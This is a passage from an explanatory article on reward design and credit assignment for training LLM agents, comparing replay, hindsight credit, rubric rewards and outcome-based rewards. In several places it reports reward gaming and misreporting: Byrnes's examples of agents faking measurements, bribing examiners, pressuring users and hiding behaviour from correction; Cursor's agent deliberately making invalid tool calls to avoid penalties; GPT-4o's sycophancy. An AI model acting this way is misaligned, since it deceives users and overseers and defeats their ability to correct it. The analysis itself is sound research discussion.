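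Suppose the predictor gives an action a score of 0.1, replay would give 0.3, and the action has a 1 in 5 chance of being checked. If it isn't checked, it keeps its 0.1, and if it is, its score becomes 0.1 + (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.2 = 1.1. The long-run average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.3, which is correct, but a single correction can be far too large.

On two question-answering benchmarks, this produced answers that were both correct and fully supported 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points more often than a baseline with the same access to replays. Both benchmarks come with an answer key and a list of the evidence each answer needs.

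Restoring the state can be harder than running the continuations. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) warns that feeding earlier text back into a language model does not exactly recreate the internal state it had when it wrote that text. The outside world is a bigger obstacle for the supplier report. The agent can use a saved copy of a web page in place of the original, but it cannot take back an email that a supplier has already read.

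### Hindsight credit

Tan and colleagues avoid replay with a method called HCAPO, which they published in March 2026. It rests on a ratio:

P(action | state, success) ÷ P(action | state)

If an agent opens the current price list in 30% of all attempts but in 45% of the successful ones, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 1.5 and the action earns extra credit. A ratio below 1 reduces the action's credit.

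HCAPO estimates the ratio by using the policy as its own critic. After an attempt, it puts the successful outcome into the prompt and calculates the probability the policy now assigns to each of the agent's actions. It divides each probability by the average for that attempt, which stands in for the action's probability without the outcome in the prompt. It then adds the resulting step credit to GRPO's advantage. This takes about 8.3% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

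With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO had a higher success rate than GRPO on both WebShop, a simulated online shop (73.8% against 66.1%), and ALFWorld (91.4% against 77.6%). However, Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO figures from an earlier paper. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.4% for GRPO on WebShop, which is higher than HCAPO's result, so the WebShop gain may come from a weak baseline. The ALFWorld gain looks safer, because *GraphHCA* reports only 73.4% for GRPO there.

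It is also unclear how well hindsight identifies the actions that mattered. The survey points out that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from contribution. If the agent guesses a delivery time and happens to be right, the guess will look sensible afterwards. HCAPO's higher success rates therefore do not prove that it finds the decisive actions. Haiyue Zhang compared an adapted version of HCAPO's credit with credit from replay and found a median within-attempt correlation of 0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero. The comparison used only three continuations per option, so it does not show that hindsight credit is useless.

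*GraphHCA*, from September 2026, calculates the same ratio without querying a model. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the chance of success after taking the action divided by the chance of success before it. If an action always leads to the same next state, these are the chances of success from the next state and from the current one. To estimate them, the method merges eight attempts at a task into one map and counts how often routes from each state reach the goal. The action's credit is the logarithm of the ratio, so an action that raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5 gets +0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.25 to 0.125 gets −0.69.

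With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop, and its calculations took less than 0.1% of the running time. It depends on different attempts passing through the same states. When a state appears in only one attempt, the method has nothing to compare and falls back on GRPO's advantage. Attempts at household tasks in a simulation often share states, but two attempts at a supplier report would rarely share one after the first few searches.

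Another experiment gives more direct evidence that it matters which steps receive the credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and gives step credit more weight where the model's response was surprising. Shuffling these weights among the steps of each attempt cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld from 96.88% to 88.54%. The higher figure comes from a single trained model, but the comparison kept both kinds of credit the same and changed only where each counted more.

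Researchers have begun to test such methods on longer searches. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has an agent cite the earlier turns that gave it important evidence, then compares those citations across attempts at the same question. A turn gets more credit if several successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do. The comparison is needed because an agent could otherwise just cite every turn. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, the method beat the strongest baselines by 8.5 percentage points with one size of model and 5.6 with another. The test set has 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

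All three benchmarks provide a dependable final score. ALFWorld checks whether the household task is complete, WebShop compares the purchase with the request, and BrowseComp-Plus has known answers. *TrajEvolve* (2026) notes that repeating the same actions in ALFWorld and WebShop reproduces the same states, which makes both easy to replay. Their tasks typically take 5 to 20 turns, far fewer than the 64 in the survey's software example. The results support the claim that better credit assignment helps when the final score is already right, but they do not test that claim on work like the supplier report.

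### What a log cannot reveal

The survey proves that a text log of past attempts may not be enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Working out credit from logs would be convenient because replaying attempts takes a lot of compute and judging actions in hindsight may confuse luck with skill.

Suppose the agent can either request a fresh quote or use a saved price. A hidden setting on the price server is on half the time. The agent happens to request a quote whenever it is on and to use the saved price whenever it is off. The log does not record the setting, and every report scores 1. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

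| Hidden setting | Action in the log | Score | Score of the other action in world 1 | Score of the other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | fresh quote | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | saved price | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, a fresh quote beats the saved price by 1 when the setting is on and ties with it when the setting is off, so its average credit is +½. In world 2, it ties when the setting is on and loses by 1 when the setting is off, so its average credit is −½. Both worlds leave the same text, actions and scores in the log, so no calculation on that log can distinguish them. Restoring the state and trying the other action would show which world is the actual one.

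The proof requires the agent's choice to correlate with something missing from the log. That can easily happen in records of human work, where a purchasing specialist may request a quote because a colleague mentioned a price rise over lunch. It is less of a risk when the log contains everything the policy saw, because the policy's partly random choice between actions can then match a hidden setting only by chance. Comparing enough attempts therefore gives the right average. This makes the proof a greater concern for learning from old records than for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy makes new attempts.

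### When every attempt fails in the same way

Every method so far needs attempts with different outcomes. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail, and replay does not help if every alternative also leads to failure, because the scores are still the same.

A policy that succeeds on 1% of attempts has only a 7.7% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, so more than nine groups in ten provide no learning signal. With 64 attempts per group, the chance of at least one success rises to 47%. A policy that succeeds too often has the same problem. In a short training test by Haiyue Zhang, only 7 of 96 groups contained both successes and failures.

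Exploration is the problem of finding better behaviour to reinforce. Karpathy ran into it at OpenAI on an early project called Universe, in which agents used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Near-random key presses and clicks earned so few rewards that the agents could not learn. Karpathy says the project lacked a language model, which begins with enough knowledge to do something sensible.

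*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) tries to get more from each rare success. When a new attempt reaches a decision that matches one from a successful attempt, the method starts a second branch with the action that worked. This reuses actions from a success in other attempts, but the policy still has to succeed once first.

A judge model that gives partial scores makes total failure less common, since four poor supplier reports can still receive different scores. But a judge can only rank the reports that the agent wrote. If the best reports depend on asking each supplier about spare capacity, and the agent never asks, even a perfect judge of finished reports cannot reinforce asking. A step reward could encourage the agent to ask, but only if someone already knew that asking was useful. This supports the view that learning is a separate difficulty, because a more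 accurate final score would not remove it.

### The reply from those who think the reward is harder

People who think the reward is the main difficulty can cite the survey's classification of the research. Two researchers coded 42 of the methods for which of six difficulties each one responds to. The most common, found in 32 methods, was weak checks on intermediate steps. On this reading, much of the work on credit assignment compensates for not having a way to judge whether a step is good.

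That judgement is hard to automate. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that judge models name the step that caused an agent to fail with at most about 14% accuracy on one benchmark.

The count of 32 is weaker evidence than it looks because it records what each paper's method is claimed to address, and the two coders agreed less on this category than on any other (0.543, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the methods are also designed to avoid relying on weak checks. HCAPO, for example, does not need anyone to label the steps, provided that the final result is reliable.

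The reply is stronger where the final result is uncertain. The survey describes assigning credit when the reward model may be wrong as "largely unsolved". It suggests giving less weight to credit when the reward model is less confident, but a reward model can be confident and still be wrong.

Suppose replay tests the misreading in report A. With an accurate judge, reports that keep the misread figures score 0.2 and reports that correct them score 0.8, so the misreading has a credit of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the judge overrates fluent writing and gives the uncorrected reports 0.9, the credit becomes 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1. Because replay computes credit accurately from the judge's scores, it then rewards the agent specifically for misreading the table. GRPO would have spread the judge's error across all 40 actions, most of them harmless.

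## The view that expert judgement can be written down and used as a reward

The judge model that overrated report A had to give a long document a single score, and fluent writing was enough to inflate it. Narrower questions are easier to judge correctly. For example, a model given the price list can usually check whether the report copied the prices correctly. People who think expert judgement can serve as a reward accept that no program can score the supplier report, but they argue that its quality breaks down into small judgements like this one, which a language model can make reliably.

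They also respond to the claim that people recognise good work without being able to specify it beforehand. They argue that someone only has to say what a good response to each request would contain, not define a good report in general.

### Reward models and their drawbacks

Developers first trained language models on non-verifiable tasks by asking people to compare answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe the standard method. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a number, r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

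P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives report D a score of 2 and report B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer D 73% of the time. The formula that converts scores into this prediction, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score new answers on its own. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

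A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not why, so the reward model has to infer whether report D won for its evidence or its headings. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe notes that reward models can come to rely on length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. When standards change, a team may have to collect those comparisons again.

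Safety standards change often, so researchers wanted them in a form that was easier to inspect and revise. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment gave a language model a written list of principles to apply. Wolfe treats both as forerunners of rubric rewards.

### From a judge's opinion to a rubric score

A judge model needs no training of its own, because a developer can put the grading criteria in its prompt. It can score one answer, compare two, or score an answer against a reference. But Wolfe notes that judges tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and that the order of two answers can affect their verdict. They are also less reliable on questions they could not answer themselves. They may give almost everything a 3 out of 5, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from.

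A rubric gives the judge more specific instructions. Training with one usually works as follows:

1. An expert writes criteria for one prompt, or a language model drafts them, often from an expert's reference answer.
2. The writer gives each criterion a weight.
3. The policy writes several answers to the prompt.
4. The judge model marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
5. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer met and divides by the total weight.
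6. GRPO compares the resulting scores within the group and updates the policy.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write step 5 as

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A verifiable task is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks. The two kinds of reward can also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combined answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open questions and did better than with either alone.

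### A medical answer with four criteria

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to do about a headache. A doctor writes three positive criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a negative one, "recommends ibuprofen", with a weight of −4, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. Gunjal and colleagues phrase negative criteria as mistakes to avoid, so an answer would earn 4 points for not recommending ibuprofen, and the weights would add up to 14.

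| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol at a safe dose | 5 | met | met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 3 | missed | met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met | met |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen | 4 | met | missed |
| Score | 14 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

Answer 2 contains everything the doctor wanted but then dangerously suggests ibuprofen if the paracetamol does not work. It scores one point out of 14 less than the safe answer. A safe answer that used difficult language would score 9/14, or 0.64, which is lower than Answer 2's score.

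In GRPO, the dangerous answer can earn a positive advantage. Suppose the group contains two more safe answers, neither of which mentions paracetamol. One meets the other three criteria and scores 9/14, while the other also uses difficult language and scores 7/14. The four advantages are then +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. The answer that recommends ibuprofen gets +0.51, so training makes it more likely. Groups like this are common early in training, when most answers are incomplete.

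Changing the formula may not help. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the weight of a pitfall and divides by the positive weights only. The first two answers then score 7/10 and 6/10, which looks like a wider gap, but the method only takes 4 from every numerator and changes the denominator from 14 to 10. GRPO subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so all four advantages stay the same.

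A larger penalty helps, but it must exceed 10, the sum of the other three weights, to place every answer that recommends ibuprofen below every answer that doesn't. The judge marked every criterion correctly in this example, so a better judge would not have fixed the problem. The doctor had to decide how much worse dangerous advice is than an incomplete answer, and a weight of −4 looks severe to someone who hasn't worked through the possible combinations of criteria.

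### What Gunjal and colleagues found

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models read a reference answer for each prompt and then wrote a rubric, averaging 7.5 criteria. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Under its rubric, a response earns 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and fewer for explaining the calculation and the reason for caution. A pitfall about the risk of overcorrection has a weight of 1 out of 23, or 4%. For training with a weighted sum, the researchers replaced such point values with fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones,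 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which raised this pitfall's share of the total to 17%.

They compared several rewards. In the simplest, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Another also gave the judge a reference answer. The rubric versions used either one generic rubric for all prompts or a separate rubric for each. Either a program calculated the weighted sum of the marks, or the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

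The overall score worked best. Compared with the simplest reward, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. The generic list did poorly because it missed what individual prompts required, which supports defining quality separately for each one.

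The weighted sum did worse than the overall score, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. The warfarin example shows one way fixed weights can fail. A judge that gives an overall score can treat the ibuprofen as disqualifying, whatever its weight.

A second experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. It gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from.

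| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the judge's score alone by 12 points. A rubric written without a reference answer gained 8 of those points, with no expert input for the individual prompts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge specific things to look for. Expert knowledge added about 4 more points, and it made little difference whether physicians wrote the criteria or a model extracted them from a reference answer. Imitating expert answers worked least well, which suggests that experts' criteria can be more useful for training than their answers.

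Rubrics also made judges more accurate. The researchers took answers that practitioners had approved for about 3,000 prompts and made a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the better version more often with a rubric, and small judges improved most. This directly supports the claim that narrower questions are easier to judge, although flaws added deliberately may be easier to spot than the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

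The HealthBench gains should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and marked the test in the main comparison. The policy may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which favours a model trained with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem because its questions have known answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

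Two other results weaken the case for encoding expert priorities precisely. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to predict how the model will fail.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues obtained expert knowledge without a reference answer for each prompt. They derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and gave source material to the judge but not to the policy. A company could similarly give its past contracts and delivery records to the judge that grades a supplier report.

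### Comparing answers with fixed references

A judge that scores answers separately has to keep its standards constant, so that a 6 always means the same thing. Choosing the better of two answers avoids this requirement. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) found that, on creative writing with a 14-billion-parameter judge, ranking stories by their separate scores was 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly.

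Wang and colleagues found that much of this advantage can disappear in training. They trained two reward models on the same human preferences. One produced a number, and the other wrote out its reasons before naming the better answer. The second was much better at choosing between answers, but policies trained on the two rewards performed almost equally well. For the second model, the reward was the probability it assigned to its verdict, which measures the model's confidence, not how much better the answer is. Rewards calculated from rankings worked better, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

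*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) keeps the comparisons and adds a fixed standard. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of reference answers, from poor to good, and rank them. During training, the judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the answer wins. With five reference reports, a supplier report that beats three of them scores 0.6, and a single mistake by the judge changes the score by only 0.2. The method beat existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its answers in blind comparisons.

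The alternative is to compare the policy's attempts with one another. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) held knockout tournaments among eight research reports on the same question, using a rubric to choose the winners. After two passes through the training data, their best setting scored 55.1 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 41.2 for GRPO with separate rubric scores and 50.7 for the best other method. The lead depended heavily on the tournament's design. Six of the ten settings beat the best other method, while the worst scored 46.0. The same model judged the reports in both training and testing.

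In such a tournament, one report always wins, even if all the reports are bad. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the training reward cannot show whether the policy is improving. Comparing the policy's reports with fixed references solves this, because if its win rate rises from 40% to 80%, it has improved by the judge's standards.

With five fixed references, there are only six possible scores, so several attempts may tie. Once the policy beats all five every time, every attempt scores 1 and GRPO gives the policy nothing to learn from. Someone would then have to find or write stronger references.

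### Rubrics that change during training

A list of criteria written before training cannot include what the policy discovers later. Suppose that in one attempt at the supplier report, the policy finds that a supplier closes its factory every August. The closure matters to the decision, but no criterion covers it, so the attempt gets no credit for it.

Shao and colleagues addressed this while training DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. A language model first searched the web and wrote initial criteria for each question, which stayed in use throughout training. At each training step, a rubric-writing model read several attempts at a question side by side, including their searches, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful findings such as the August closure, and others penalised bad behaviour such as copying source text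 word for word to make citations look accurate.

The list would soon become too long, so the method removes any added criterion on which all attempts score the same. It then keeps only the remaining criteria on which scores vary most. This suits GRPO, which relies on differences in score between attempts, but the criteria that vary most are not necessarily the most important. If no attempt asks suppliers about spare capacity, the method would remove an added criterion that rewards asking, however useful the question might be.

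Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research system. The changing criteria account for only a small part of that gain. In a separate comparison, training with only the initial criteria gave an average up to 2 points lower, although the gap was still widening as training continued.

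Searching before writing the criteria also helped. In a shorter test starting from an average score of 54.7, criteria based on a search raised the average to 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written from memory and 54.8 for a single general prompt used for all questions. A judge cannot use a rubric to check a claim about recent events if the rubric's author didn't know about them.

The method also worked without a powerful judge. Shao and colleagues replaced the OpenAI models that wrote and applied the rubrics with the small model they had started training DR Tulu from. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the OpenAI models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. This supports the constructive view, because it suggests that careful questions can get useful rewards from a judge no more capable than the model being trained.

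### Turning a hundred expert judgements into a reward

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, from the investment company Vanguard, reports a way to make more use of limited expert time when training the company's query-rewriting agent.

Experts graded about 100 questions, each paired with a rewrite, and explained each grade. Their explanations covered four qualities, which became a single rubric for every question: keeping the user's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping important names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge model marks each quality 0, 1 or 2. A rewrite marked 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. Before training, the researchers checked that the judge's scores agreed with expert labels they had set aside. They then blended the rubric score with an automatic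 measure of how well the search worked.

That automatic measure also offers a fix for the problem in the warfarin example. It multiplies the search score by a factor that falls as low as 0.4 when a rewrite loses the question's meaning, so good results elsewhere cannot fully make up for a serious fault.

| Reward | Groups with differing scores | Answer found in the top three documents |
|---|---|---|
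| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded search score gave GRPO far more groups to learn from, but the model did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the expert rubric improved the results by 2 points, and varying its share of the reward from 15% to 45% made almost no difference. Two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. The experts' judgement therefore contributed something that more detailed scoring alone did not.

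The paper's headline gain of 6 points compares the rubric with the hit-or-miss reward, which made the model worse than no rewriting. The 2-point gain is a fairer measure. The experiment used public questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward relied on those answers. The experiment therefore shows that a little expert time can improve a reward, but not that the method works where no answer exists.

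### What the authors left out

The main objection to all these methods is that a rubric records only what its writers thought of, so it could miss a problem like the supplier that belongs to the company's main competitor. The ethics statement in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* acknowledges that a few experts' biases and blind spots can spread through the trained model and affect which documents users see.

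Supporters reply that people can read a rubric and repair it. Gunjal and colleagues' data contains an example. They say their pitfall criteria are worded so that an answer earns credit for avoiding a mistake. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so a judge that took it literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. Anyone who reads the rubric can find this error and correct it in one line. A reward model with the same fault has no line to edit, so its developers would have to notice the pattern in its scores and collect new comparisons.

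A written rubric also makes disagreements visible. Before training starts, the manager and the head of production can argue about whether reliable delivery deserves 3 points or 5. With a reward model, their disagreement would be hidden among thousands of comparisons.

Someone must still notice a fault before it can be repaired, and a model in training may find a gap before any reader does. The reply is also strongest for the weighted sum, where people can trace a low score to a particular criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge combined the criteria itself, but then people can read the rubric without being able to see why the judge gave a 7 instead of a 5. Such a judge might mark down a fault that no criterion mentions, such as the competitor's ownership of the supplier, but the experiments did not test this.

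## The view that rewards should come from real outcomes and finished work

Some researchers would avoid the gaps in rubrics by using a standard of quality that they think already exists, either in what happens after people act on a piece of work or in good work that people have already produced. For the supplier report, the standard would come from a year of deliveries or from the company's archive of past reports.

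### Rewards from measured consequences

The best-known proposal for learning from consequences is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which objects to rewards based on "human prejudgement". For example, an expert might grade a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. The grade then reflects what the expert expects to happen, so an agent trained on such grades cannot discover a good strategy that the expert underrates.

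They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the agent's environment. A health assistant could learn from heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People's own reports also count if they describe a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty, which an expert who had only read the recipe would have to guess.

No single measurement suits every request, so Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network that combines measurements according to the user's goal. The agent learns from plentiful measurements, while users correct the network with a much smaller amount of feedback on how satisfied they are.

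Suppose an agent chooses packaging suppliers, and its reward is minus the yearly cost, minus a penalty for each late delivery.

| Supplier | Yearly cost (dollars) | Late deliveries | Reward with a penalty of 1,000 | Reward with a penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100,000 | 8 | −108,000 | −116,000 |
| Y | 110,000 | 2 | −112,000 | −114,000 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the agent learns to choose supplier X. The packing line then stops several times, the manager complains, and the network raises the penalty to 2,000, which makes supplier Y the better choice. Nobody had to decide in advance how heavily to penalize a late delivery, which is an advantage over a rubric. But the new penalty came from the manager's complaint rather than from the delivery records, and the head of production might have complained sooner and pushed it higher.

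Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly from experience but argues that rewards from real outcomes leave the goal unspecified. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, an agent can raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is a Spanish exam result, a sufficiently capable agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user into expressing it.

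Byrnes doesn't think adjusting the reward network solves this. Suppose the network sets weights on 100 measurements, and every possible set of weights rewards some dangerous behaviour. A better method of choosing among those sets would still choose a dangerous one. Byrnes challenges Silver and Sutton to write a reward function that makes supporting human well-being an AI's overall goal, and promises to show how an agent could exploit it.

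Silver and Sutton partly answer this in their original paper, arguing that users could correct an agent's reward just as people already change the imperfect targets they set for one another when they see someone exploiting them. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes accepts that training an agent, looking for faults and fixing the reward works today. They disagree about future agents that can foresee a correction and hide their behaviour to avoid it. Byrnes says that rewarding only short-term results might reduce this danger, but would lose the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

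Byrnes's examples do not prove that every combination of measurements is dangerous. But a milder version of the problem can arise without a superhuman agent. If the packaging agent also negotiates contracts, it can avoid the penalty for late deliveries by agreeing to later delivery dates. Every box then arrives on time, but the packing line still runs out of boxes. The manager can fix this reward, but only after working out why the line stopped despite a perfect delivery record.

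### A year of waiting for a noisy answer

Even an accurate delivery record is a weak training signal. Suppose one supplier is late on 5% of deliveries and another on 10%, and each makes 52 deliveries a year. If lateness is random, the worse supplier has about a 12% chance of having fewer late deliveries that year, and about a 10% chance of a tie.

GRPO also needs several scores to compare. If four reports each recommend a different supplier and the company signs with one, only one report will have a score after a year of waiting.

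This may explain where businesses have adopted reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that deployment is more common where repeated decisions produce dense records and frequent feedback. Even there, the learning system usually controls one narrow component. Choosing a packaging supplier once a year produces far fewer records and much less frequent feedback.

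Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world results, such as those of drug trials, take time. They hope to revive value functions that learn from unfinished sequences of events, and suggest using models that predict an action's consequences. A model trained on past contracts could predict next year's deliveries within seconds. But an agent trained on those predictions also learns from the model's errors, so the reward is again a proxy that the agent can exploit.

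### Users as a faster source of feedback

Users often react within minutes, so their replies are an attractive substitute for slow outcomes. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. The team tested the idea on records of senior software engineers at its own company using a coding assistant:

1. The team collected 125,528 trajectories.
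2. A judge model read each reply from an engineer and labelled the assistant's preceding work as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote evidence for its label and choose neutral when the reply was ambiguous.
3. The team divided the assistant's output into spans, each covering its work on one request.
4. Training made positive spans more likely and negative spans less likely. The model simply learned to imitate the neutral ones.

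The method, called Span-KTO, measures the change in a span's probability as

r(span) = Σ log [P(token | current model) ÷ P(token | original model)]

where the sum covers every token in the span. If the current model makes each of ten tokens 1.1 times as likely as the original did, r is 10 × log 1.1, or about 0.95. Training pushes r above a running average for positive spans and below it for negative ones. It uses the old records throughout, so the model makes no new attempts as it would in GRPO. The team chose not to train a reward model on the replies because a stronger policy could exploit its mistakes.

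On Aone-bench, a private software benchmark, the trained model solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates all the assistant's output equally. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 59.8% and 54.2%. Removing bad examples does not explain the improvement. In a separate test, leaving the negative spans, where the work annoyed the engineers, out of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, so those spans still contained useful material.

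This is good evidence that users' reactions can improve a model, but these users were unusually well placed to judge its work. Senior engineers can read the code, run it and see an error message. Even so, 76.6% of their replies after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. The team explains that satisfied engineers usually move on to the next request, but a manager who has not noticed the misread price table would also move on.

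Edits can be more informative than replies. If the manager corrects a price in the report, the correction shows where the mistake was. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways of learning from such changes and finds that no single method is always best, but a combination worked best in both domains tested. However, edits show only the mistakes that the editor noticed.

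The software company Cursor goes further and trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor releases a new version every five hours, and users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the agent also found ways to avoid penalties. Cursor initially discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because questions carried no penalty.

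### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more serious failure with user feedback when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the sycophancy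 in combination.

OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users before release, but this extra feedback did not reveal the problem, and the users seemed to like the model. Its automated tests also looked good, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' vague prejudgement was a better guide here than users' measured reactions, which counts against the argument that measurements should replace expert opinion.

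Silver and Sutton could reply that a thumbs-up is not a real outcome. Someone who rates advice immediately after reading it hasn't yet seen the consequences, so the rating is a prejudgement by a less expert judge. The distinction is fair, but their own proposal would use satisfaction ratings to correct the reward, and users who enjoy flattery would push it toward flattery.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it means waiting longer for feedback, and quick ratings were attractive because they avoided that wait.

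Learning from outcomes assumes that everything people care about eventually shows up in a measurement or in a complaint from someone who can see the problem. This assumption fails for the supplier owned by the company's main competitor. The supplier could deliver cheap boxes on time for years while the competitor uses the orders to estimate the company's sales. The delivery record would look excellent, and the manager would see no reason to complain.

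### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Finished work can be used for training right away because the result already exists. If the company has an old supplier report that specialists approved, that report can serve as the reference answer. The policy reads the original request and writes out its reasoning. A program then calculates how likely the policy is to produce the approved report after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the report more likely gets a higher reward.

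Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions of this reward, including

probability reward = P(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

log-probability reward = log P(reference answer | prompt, reasoning)

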